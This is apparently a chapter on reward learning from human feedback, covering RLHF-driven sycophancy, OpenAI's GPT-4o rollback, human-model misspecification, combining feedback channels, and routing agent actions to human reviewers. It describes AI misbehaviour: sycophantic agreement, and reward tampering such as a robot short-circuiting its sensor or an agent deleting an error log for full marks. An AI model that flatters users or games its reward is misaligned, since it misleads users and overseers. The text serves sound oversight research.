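Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a bias in reviewers' preferences leads to sycophancy in the trained model. At first, training makes agreement more common if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than other answers to the same prompts.

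In a simplified case, every agreeing answer gets the same score and every other answer gets a score lower by a fixed gap. Training then changes the odds of agreement to

new odds = old odds × exp(gap / c),

where c controls how far training can move the model from its original behaviour, as in direct preference optimisation. Suppose a model initially agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and the gap is only 0.05 points. With c = 0.1, agreement rises to 41 per cent. With c = 0.02, which lets the model move further, it rises to 84 per cent. The reviewers are equally biased in both cases.

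Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty, which lowers the reward of answers that agree with the user just enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. In the simplified case, subtracting 0.05 points from agreeing answers would return the rate to 30 per cent. To use the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to recognise agreement and to tell it apart from correctness. The penalty also does not remove the sycophancy that the original model already had.

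A practical test is to ask an agent the same question twice, stating opposite beliefs in the two prompts. The programmer at the billing company could say in one prompt that rounding causes the wrong invoices and in the other that it does not. If the agent's diagnosis follows the programmer's suggestion each time, the approval it receives is weak evidence that it found the fault.

### The GPT-4o rollback

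In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the ratings, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the problem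 they caused.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. It started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

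The user trial could not independently check the training signal, because both relied on what users liked in the moment. OpenAI wrote in its first post on the rollback, quoted by Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. The lesson for other developers is to include at least one measure that an agent can't improve by pleasing the person who rates it.

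### Checking approval against later outcomes

One such measure is what happens after the approval. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a reviewer who judges an answer immediately has to predict its consequences, and that the answer itself can distort the prediction. They propose the following procedure, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. The model gives its answer.
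2. A simulator produces a plausible account of what happens if the person acts on it.
3. The reviewer sees this account and only then rates the answer.
4. The developer trains the model on the later rating.

At the billing company, a reviewer might approve a repair because the agent reports that refunds now work. In the hindsight version, she would first see a simulated month of invoices, including one for a customer whose refund is missing.

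Liang and colleagues show that this reduces the incentive to distort predictions, even when the simulated outcomes come from the model's own picture of the world. They report that, after training on a single task, their method consistently did better than the alternatives on separate tests of truthfulness and trustworthiness. But a simulation can only help with consequences it includes. If the simulation includes no cancelled orders, it will not reveal the missing refund.

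Real outcomes avoid this problem but take time. The company must record which action led to which result, wait long enough for any harm to appear, and follow up on runs that nobody complained about. Some outcomes are ambiguous, since a month without complaints could mean that the invoices were right or that customers did not check them.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The remaining errors come from the assumptions that connect behaviour to goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. This requires a model of how people turn goals into actions, including all of their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this model a planner and show that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate the planner from the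 goal.

Suppose an employee refuses to let the agent delete a backup. Here are two explanations:

- She wants to keep the backup, and she chooses the action that best serves her goal.
- She wants to lose the backup, and she chooses the action that worst serves her goal.

Both explanations predict the refusal, and their predictions would still be identical if the system watched her in every possible situation. If planner p turns reward function R into her behaviour, the opposite planner turns −R into the same behaviour. Any other reward function also fits if we assume a planner that ignores the reward function and does whatever she does.

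When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. The explanation with the reversed goal is about as simple as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs. Some useless explanations are simpler still. One assumes that the employee gets a point for each thing she does and wants as many points as possible. Under this explanation, every slip counts as intended, so an agent that adopted it would copy her mistakes.

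Goals may still be knowable despite this argument. People constantly judge that a friend is tired, impulsive or misinformed, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. A designer has to build these in because the system cannot find them by observing behaviour.

Designers usually choose a plausible model of the person that is partly wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared inference using the right model with inference using the noisy-choice model. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. Under the noisy-choice model,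 this choice implies that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to them. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts quick patches because she does not think ahead to the end of the month could appear not to care about refunds.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person is perfect, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. Their example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the system happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

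They then prove that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average error in the human model.

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predicted choices differ from the person's. The constant k is larger when choices distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. The main condition is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Many simulated biases seem to satisfy this condition, but it fails in a simple navigation problem.

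Hong and colleagues tested the idea in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played the game, and many crashed because they misjudged the effect of gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play, then gradually moved the system's assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. A real reviewer's goals have many more parts that the system could infer wrongly because of an error in its model.

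Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They count two reward functions as identical if both rank every strategy in the same order, and as far apart if optimising one could be a serious mistake under the other. By this measure, even a tiny error in what we assume about how much a person values later rewards, or about how they think the world works, can lead us to infer a reward function that is nearly unrelated to the true one.

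Suppose, for example, that entering a room gains a person 99 points and leaving it one step later loses her 100. If she values each step's points at 99 per cent of the previous step's, the visit is worth 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 to her, so she is indifferent. At 98 per cent, it would be worth 1 point. If both amounts were a million times larger, she would still be indifferent, but the visit would be worth a million points at 98 per cent. A system that assumes 98 per cent would infer from her indifference that the room has no value, whether the error was 1 point or a million.

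Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier work for measuring the numerical distance between two reward functions, since small differences can reverse a ranking. They also object that it assumes a single best-fitting reward function, when usually many fit. Their own results, however, describe the worst case over a very wide range of possible rewards, including strange ones like the room. The results show that inference has no general guarantee, but not how often it fails badly with ordinary goals. A designer who can rule out strange rewards may do much better, provided the true reward is still among the candidates.

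The two papers also suggest studying mistakes about the person's foresight or beliefs before refining β, because those mistakes can do damage even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of strategies if the noisy-choice model is otherwise correct and the system knows the person's behaviour exactly. Overestimating β can still be harmful when the system has only a few answers, as in the earlier simulations.

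### Making assumptions about bias explicit

A model that fits a reviewer's behaviour well may still be wrong about her goals, because the useless explanations also fit perfectly. A better test uses tasks where the goal is known. The billing company could tell reviewers exactly how many points are deducted for each fault, including faults that appear at the end of the month, and ask them to choose between repairs. If they keep accepting quick patches that score badly, they are probably giving too little weight to later faults. This extends the method for estimating β from questions with known answers by checking whether the mistakes lean in one direction, as well as how often they occur.

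The designer can then state the assumption specifically enough for others to dispute, such as "reviewers understand refunds but underestimate faults that take more than a week to appear". Supporting it requires evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain, and reason to believe that the bias seen in the artificial task also occurs in real work. Someone must also have the authority to decide what counts as a mistake, because a reviewer who accepts a quick patch may be short-sighted or may know that the company will replace the billing system next month.

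If several assumptions remain plausible, the designer can infer a reward function under each and check whether these functions lead to different actions. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, using training methods that account for the possibility that the reward is wrong, and combining behaviour with other sources of information. Another source helps most when its errors have different causes from the errors in inferring rewards from behaviour.

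## Combining several kinds of feedback

A feedback channel is a way for a person to inform an agent, such as a comparison, a demonstration or a stop. Combining channels can expose an error that a single channel would keep repeating, but only if the channels fail in different cases. If they fail in the same cases, the developer gets the same mistake from each and treats their agreement as confirmation. For example, if reviewers judge the billing repair from a log, comparing more logs will not reveal what the logs omit, but a programmer who opens the database and demonstrates the repair might.

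### What each channel reveals

| Channel | What it reveals | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two runs the person prefers | Both runs may be unacceptable, and close pairs produce many mistakes |
| Rating | How good a run seems to the person | People use the scale differently and judge against their own expectations |
| Demonstration | A complete way of doing the task | The person may lack the skill or a usable interface |
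| Correction | What to change in a particular run | One change usually alters several things at once |
| Description | A general rule, such as "avoid the live database" | The wording may cover too much or too little |
| Stop | That carrying on looked worse than stopping | The agent does not learn what was wrong or what to do instead |

Ratings can be hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded or punished a system according to how well it did compared with their expectations, so a thumbs-up for a mediocre repair may mean only that the programmer expected worse. Descriptions can mislead an agent that takes them literally. An agent told "do not touch the live database" could obey by doing nothing, but an employee who wanted nothing done would have said so.

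### Reading a comparison and a stop as the same kind of evidence

Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice. To interpret a piece of feedback, the developer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, and a mapping from each option to the agent behaviour it stands for. The noisy-choice formula then becomes

P(choice | r) = exp(β × r(chosen behaviour)) / Σ exp(β × r(behaviour)),

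where r is a candidate reward function and the sum covers every option.

In a comparison, the person chooses between the two runs on the screen, and each option represents itself. In a demonstration, the person chooses from all the runs they could have shown. When a person stops an agent, they choose between stopping it and doing nothing. Doing nothing represents the run the agent was about to complete, while stopping represents the run up to that moment, followed by the agent staying where it is.

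Suppose the developer does not know whether the billing company minds edits to its live customer database. A "strict" reward function subtracts 3 points for a live edit, and a "relaxed" one subtracts nothing. Both give 2 points for a finished repair and subtract 1 if the agent takes the slower route through a test copy. The slow, safe run therefore scores 1 point under either function. The quick run with a live edit scores −1 under the strict function and 2 under the relaxed one.

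A reviewer compares the two runs and prefers the slow one. On another day, the programmer stops the agent just before a live edit, which leaves a run worth 0 points. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| What the person did | If the strict function is right | If the relaxed function is right |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the slow, safe run | 88% | 27% |
| Stopped the agent before the live edit | 73% | 12% |

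The comparison multiplies the odds in favour of the strict function by about 3.3, and the stop multiplies them by about 6.1. If the odds start even, the two together raise them to about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

Each channel can have its own β. The developer can set a lower one for stops, because programmers also stop agents when they are going to lunch or when the run is costing too much. With a β of 0.2, the stop multiplies the odds by only 1.4, and the combined confidence falls to 82 per cent.

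The developer can also be wrong about which options the person had. According to the formula, a programmer who lets the live edit go ahead provides evidence of 3.3 to 1 that the company does not mind. But a programmer who was away from the screen made no choice. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk when nobody shows the person an explicit list of options. People approve nearly all the prompts they see, so an agent that counted every action nobody stopped as an endorsement would soon be very confident about things nobody had decided.

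The same paper also proposes learning from which feedback channel a person chooses. A programmer might stop the agent instead of correcting it because the run is beyond repair, or because stopping takes one keypress and a correction takes ten minutes. The developer would need to account for this difference in effort before inferring much from the choice.

### When agreement should raise confidence

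Multiplying the odds is valid only if the errors are independent once the true reward function is fixed. Suppose the programmer is right about 75 per cent of repairs and a tester is right about 70 per cent. Starting from even odds, the programmer's approval gives 3 to 1 that a repair is good. If the tester also approves and her errors are independent, the odds become

(75/25) × (70/30) = 7 to 1,

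or 87.5 per cent.

Now suppose the tester reads the programmer's verdict and copies it, except for a slip one time in ten. She is still right 70 per cent of the time, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. But when the two agree, the repair is good only 75 per cent of the time, the same as with the programmer's verdict alone.

The tester's accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring each reviewer separately would not tell the two cases apart. The developer has to look at which items the reviewers both get wrong. Two reviewers can also share errors without talking to each other, for instance because both rely on the agent's own summary.

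### How much the testers added to the classifier

We can do this calculation for Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, because testers and the auto mode classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of them. Anthropic reports that the testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of all the commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only six, or 5.2 per cent. They caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier also caught. If the cases are independent of each other, chance alone would produce a result of six or fewer less than one time in 100. A likely explanation is that some commands look less dangerous than others, both to people and to software.

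The classifier alone caught 89.0 per cent of the commands, and adding the testers raised this to 89.6 per cent, or 943 commands. The gain was small mainly because the testers caught too few commands, rather than because they caught the same ones as the classifier. Even if the errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been only 90.5 per cent. Reviewers who caught 80 per cent independently of the classifier would have raised it to about 98 per cent.

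The gain also has to justify the work. For every 175 dangerous commands, the testers caught one that the classifier missed. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, then at the same catch rates people would have to review about 17,500 prompts for each additional catch. This result applies to people clicking through ordinary approval prompts. A person who sees different evidence than the classifier does might catch a larger share of what it misses.

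### Choosing the next question

A system that can ask for several kinds of feedback should ask for whichever will teach it the most. The usual measure is expected information:

expected information = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the sum is over every possible answer. When two hypotheses are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. From there, an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time removes 0.53 bits on average, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time removes 0.03. A question that people answer well can at first remove about 18 times as much uncertainty as one they answer poorly.

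Jeon and colleagues used this measure to choose between channels in simulations. Demonstrations were best early on, when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustments. Some developers already followed that order as a rule of thumb.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the rule is unreliable because the best feedback channel depends on β, which measures how reliable people are. In their simulations, demonstrations provided the most information when people were highly reliable, and comparisons provided the most when people made many mistakes, even when β was the same for both channels.

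For example, suppose there are 100 ways to repair the billing code. The company's goal is one of two candidates, each of which gives 1 point to a different repair and nothing to the other 99. Only the two repairs that can score a point are informative. With β = 2, a person asked to demonstrate a repair picks one of these two only about 8 per cent of the time, because there are 98 others to choose by mistake. If the system instead asks the person to compare just the two informative repairs, they pick the right one 88 per cent of the time. With β = 10, the person would demonstrate the right repair more than 99 per cent of the time. A demonstration could then distinguish between many candidate goals at once, whereas a comparison has only two possible answers.

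A wrong β therefore leads the system to ask poor questions and to misinterpret the answers. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, people were bad at demonstrations (β = 0.1), better at stops (1), and very good at comparisons (10). Knowing these values was particularly useful for choosing questions. In another simulation, people were best at demonstrations, and the default β was too high for every kind of feedback. The right values then mattered mainly for interpreting the answers. The simulations did not account for how long each kind of feedback takes. Jeon and colleagues note that a developer can include this time, for example by comparing information per minute.

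Which kind of feedback is most informative also depends on the number of questions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each kind narrows the set of reward functions that fit the feedback. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the set most, because each one implies that the demonstrated run is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, since they can rank any two runs, including runs that start in different places. Stops narrowed it least in both cases, because a stop provides information only about what lay ahead on one run.

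Yet stops did better than comparisons in a grid world with lava when the system chose its queries at random. People stop a robot just before it enters lava, and lava was the most important thing for the robot to learn about. Two random runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so comparing them usually taught the robot little about it. This is a reason to keep stops as a training signal for rare, serious harms.

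Larian and colleagues also prove that some uncertainty remains however much feedback a person gives in a single environment. If the billing company's test data contain no cancelled orders, no comparison, demonstration or stop will show how the agent should handle one. Their method first selects a few environments that expose different parts of the reward function, then selects the feedback within them. It left almost no regret in unseen environments, while the same number of queries spread at random left considerably more. The method assumes a teacher who knows the true reward function and makes no mistakes, so its results are an upper limit on what carefully chosen test cases can achieve with real people.

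### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared a wider range of channels than most earlier work. Six of their ten environments involved simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. A program with access to the true reward function produced six kinds of feedback:

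- ratings of short clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by well-trained agents
- corrections, in which a well-trained agent replaced a clip with a better one from the same starting point
- descriptions, which gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- descriptive preferences, which compared two such groups.

The researchers generated about 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback for each environment and repeated the process five times. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, then trained agents on each reward model.

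Comparisons, the standard choice for language models, had no general advantage over other kinds of feedback. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In the swimming task and in a task with a four-legged body, agents fell well short of those trained on the true reward.

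How closely a reward model matched the true reward function was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Humanoid agents came close to expert performance although their reward models correlated only weakly with the true reward, while four-legged agents were mediocre despite a high correlation. Developers comparing feedback channels should therefore check how the trained agents behave, as well as how accurately each reward model predicts held-out judgements.

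Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the true scores from which they generated the feedback. Reward models based on ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Those based on descriptions were more stable. Those based on demonstrations changed less, but started with a lower correlation. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar clips.

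These rankings do not show which kind of feedback people are best at giving. The simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward over each group, which a person would find very hard to supply. It is also unclear how much noise in a demonstration is equivalent to a given amount in a rating. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and call for measurements from real people.

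One study combined six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of their reward models. A second version gave more weight to models that appeared more certain. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback and clearly beat the average of the six. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the six kinds works better than combining them all.

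Weighting by certainty does not solve the problem, partly because the certainty estimates may be inaccurate. The researchers estimated a model's certainty from how closely several versions of it agreed. But versions trained on the same feedback can agree because they have all learned the same systematic error, and the average then gives that error extra weight.

### Using another signal to explain a correction

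One kind of feedback can also resolve an ambiguity in another. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop. The push also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. Any of these effects could be the reason for the push, and repeating it would not show which.

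A person can give feedback by editing the scene while the robot's motion is replayed unchanged, for example by moving a laptop in a virtual copy of the room. Since the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain why the person now finds the motion acceptable. Scene edits can also express preferences unrelated to the robot's motion, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. Corrections to the robot still work better for preferences about speed or posture.

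Ngui and colleagues tested this with a robot that needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of the four models could learn this preference from corrections to the robot alone. When the researchers added examples in which the laptop moved away, a model with built-in measures of the distance between the arm and each object learned the preference almost correctly. Two models that had to learn such relations themselves marked too wide an area as forbidden, and an older method failed. The added examples were therefore useful only to a model that could represent the difference between the explanations. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so it is not yet known whether other people find scene edits natural.

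The same idea would work for software. If the programmer refuses a command that deletes a table, the developer could ask whether the programmer would still refuse the same command if the table held only test records, or if it had been backed up that morning. The programmer's answers would show whether she objected to deletion in general, to the loss of customer data, or to the lack of a backup.

### When one source is corrupt

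*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical argument for cross-checking. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible score. More time in the shower only produces more high scores. The billing company would have the same problem if a script gave the agent full marks whenever the error log was empty, and the agent learned it could delete the log.

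The researchers call any difference between the observed and true reward "corruption", whether it comes from a faulty sensor, a software bug or a deceived supervisor. They show that an agent can't solve the problem without some assumption about where corruption occurs. For every world in which the scores are accurate, there is a mirror world in which the true rewards are reversed and corruption reverses them back. The agent observes the same scores in both worlds, so it can't tell which behavior earns a high true reward. The researchers measure regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knows which world it is in. If every reward function and every form of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee a regret less than half that of the worst possible agent. The robot has as much reason to suspect the score for baking a cake as the score for showering.

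Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that designers have made some situations safe, such as those in the laboratory, and that only a limited number of other situations are corrupt. Even then, an agent that tries to work out which scores are corrupt can do almost as badly as possible if the scores are its only evidence. The robot learns the value of the shower only from a reading taken there, where its sensor is broken.

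A source of feedback that does not depend on the agent being in the shower can break this circle. The researchers conclude that richer data can sometimes eliminate the effect of systematic sensor errors. They consider two approaches particularly safe: learning values from stories, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a supervisor evaluates only some of what the agent does. The agent can also learn by watching a person's behaviour, but it may mistake what the person does in a situation for a wish to stay there, and then greatly overvalue that situation.

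If at most q sources can be wrong about a situation and the rest report its true value, 2q + 1 sources are enough for a majority to be right. Three sources are therefore enough if one might be corrupt, but three dashboards that all read the deleted error log count as one source. A useful third source for the billing company would be a sample of invoices that an accountant recalculates from the original orders.

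Everitt and colleagues also suggest limiting how hard the agent pursues the highest score. If one of 100 high-scoring options is corrupt, an agent that picks among them at random will choose it 1 per cent of the time, while an agent that always takes the top score may choose it every time. Random choice works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and it sacrifices some performance.

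### Routing judgements between people and AI raters

Many developers now use AI models as raters alongside people. They can average the two sets of ratings or route each case to whichever rater is more likely to judge it correctly.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in answer to users. Raters had to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the majority. The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of about five people.

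People nevertheless did better on the sentences that the AI rater found difficult. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI rater was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent. The gain from routing is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI rater's accuracy on them),

which here is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. It rose further, to 91.3 per cent, when the people also saw search results and evidence that the AI rater had found, without its verdict. The researchers picked the 62 per cent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

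Routing can also use people's confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested several rules after calibrating the human's and the AI's confidence, or adjusting them on a separate set of cases to match how often each rater was right. One rule uses the human answer whenever the AI rater's confidence is below a threshold. A stricter rule also requires the person to be confident. A third takes the answer with the higher calibrated confidence.

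These rules have not transferred well to a broader range of safety tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included unsafe agent plans, deceptive model behaviour, factual questions and bias. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of items by plurality vote, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. The outcomes overlapped as follows:

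| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either people or Sonnet had given it, and would reach 78.0 per cent. Both were wrong on the other 22 per cent of items, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Still, the errors of people and a model were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), so a person may provide a more useful second opinion than another model of similar ability.

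None of this potential showed up in the average results. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pair of raters. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better single source, though some combinations gained.

The main difficulty is recognising when the AI rater is wrong. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer about 73 per cent of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Jain and colleagues had an easier problem in some respects, since they used one task and a confidence measure based on 50 attempts. Shi and colleagues fitted each rule across several datasets and applied it to all eight, including two that were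 not used for fitting. These differences may explain why the results differ, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

Shi and colleagues also found that showing people an AI model's suggestions made their errors more like the model's. In one arrangement, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong on its own fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, a company that wants an independent second opinion should collect the person's answer before showing them the model's.

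AI ratings can also help decide how many people should judge a case. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people agreed with each other more when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. A developer could therefore assign fewer reviewers to clear cases and more to ambiguous ones. This saves money where disagreement is the main problem, but it could make oversight worse where people and models share a mistake, because those cases would look clear and get the fewest reviewers.

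### Choosing and testing channels

A company should choose an additional feedback channel that can catch the error it is worried about. If reviewers of the billing agent can't see what happened in the database, an accountant with a sample of invoices adds much more than a second reviewer with the same screen. The developer can weight the channels by estimating β for each one from questions with known answers. Three reviewers who all relied on the agent's summary should count for less than three who checked independently.

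A company can use planted errors to test whether two checks tend to miss the same errors. It needs to measure how often the second check catches errors that the first one missed, which takes many planted errors. If a classifier misses 11 per cent of them, the company needs to plant about 870 to get 96 misses, enough to measure a reviewer's catch rate on those misses to within 10 percentage points. The company can save reviewers' time by running the classifier alone on a large set of planted errors, then showing reviewers only the ones it missed, mixed with acceptable actions.

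The company should also compare the whole combination with its best single channel on new cases, because the results in Walker2d and on the safety tasks show that a combination can do worse.

### When channels conflict

Suppose the programmer approves a repair and the tester rejects it. If their errors are independent, the formula multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by odds of 3 to 7, giving 9 to 7, or 56 per cent in favour of the repair. If the tester instead copies the programmer with occasional slips, her rejection is one of those slips, and confidence in the repair stays at 75 per cent.

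A conflict can be more useful than this calculation suggests, because it may mean that one person saw something the other did not. Suppose reviewers gave high ratings to runs like the one the programmer stopped. They may have seen a tidy report, while the programmer saw a command to edit the live database. Averaging their judgements would give the run a middling score, when it is probably either fine or unacceptable. The developer should keep both possibilities open and ask a question that distinguishes them, such as whether the reviewers would still approve if they knew about the live edit. Until someone answers, the agent can look for an action acceptable in either case, as the robot does when it takes the detour around possible lava.

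Sometimes the people giving feedback want different things. The product manager may accept a risk to old invoices that the accountant does not, and more feedback won't resolve the disagreement because it isn't about facts. Someone with the authority has to decide, and the developer should record the decision as a rule instead of hoping that the reward model will learn it.

Stops need separate treatment from other feedback because a stop is a command as well as evidence. It should take effect immediately, even if all the other feedback on the run is positive, and the developer can work out afterwards why the person stopped it. Jeon and colleagues make the related point that designers of safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, may need to fix certain constraints in advance so that later feedback cannot weaken them.

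## Choosing which actions wait for a person

Escalation means sending an action to a person instead of letting the agent or an automated filter decide. Each escalation leaves the reviewer with less attention for the actions that follow. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 released agent systems they examined ask people to approve actions while the agent runs. None of the five kinds of protection they compared combined strong security with a low burden on the user. They recommend involving people more in riskier actions, which requires a rule for deciding which actions a person should see.

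### Attention as a budget

Suppose the billing agent takes 200 actions in a session. Four of them are harmful, and they are evenly spread. The programmer reviews all 200 and does as well as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. One harmful action falls among the first 50 and three come later, so the expected number of catches is

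1 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32.

Now suppose a filter forwards only 20 actions, which include 80 per cent of the harmful ones, and lets the rest go ahead. The programmer never gets past the early part of the session, and the expected number of catches is

4 × 0.80 × 0.17 = 0.54.

The filter removes 90 per cent of the work and raises the number of harmful actions caught by about 70 per cent. But on average, almost 3.5 of the four harmful actions still go ahead.

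The programmer could spend the saved time on the 20 remaining prompts. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts take about 33 minutes, which would allow 100 seconds for each of the 20. Harmful actions would also make up 16 per cent of what she sees instead of 2 per cent, and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are common. If these changes raised her catch rate to 60 per cent, she would catch 1.9 of the four harmful actions. Even a perfect reviewer could catch only 3.2, because the filter lets the other 0.8 through.

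Reviewing the other 180 actions after these 20 would add about 0.06 catches at the original rates, or one for every 3,200 prompts. The catch rates come from paid testers and clearly dangerous commands, so the totals are only illustrative.

People also respond to the burden of approval prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

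### Harm, reversibility and uncertainty

For each action, the company can let it go ahead, block it, or ask a person. Suppose a harmful action takes 1,000 minutes of staff time to repair, blocking an acceptable action wastes 10 minutes, and asking takes one minute. The reviewer catches a share c of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of acceptable ones. If q is the chance that the action is harmful, the expected costs in minutes are:

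- allow: 1,000 × q
- block: 10 × (1 − q)
- ask: 1 + 1,000 × q × (1 − c) + 0.05 × 10 × (1 − q)

The following table shows which option costs least.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Allow if the chance of harm is | Ask a person if it is | Block if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | below 0.2% | 0.2% to 4.1% | above 4.1% |
| 17% | below 0.9% | 0.9% to 1.0% | above 1.0% |
| 5% | below 1.0% | never | above 1.0% |

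A good reviewer is worth consulting on a fairly wide range of uncertain actions, but if the reviewer's catch rate is 5 per cent, the company would do better to let the filter decide everything.

The first threshold is higher when an action can be reversed. If a backup lets the company repair the harm in 20 minutes instead of 1,000, even the reviewer who catches 80 per cent is worth asking only when the chance of harm is above 9 per cent. This assumes that someone notices the harm while the backup still exists.

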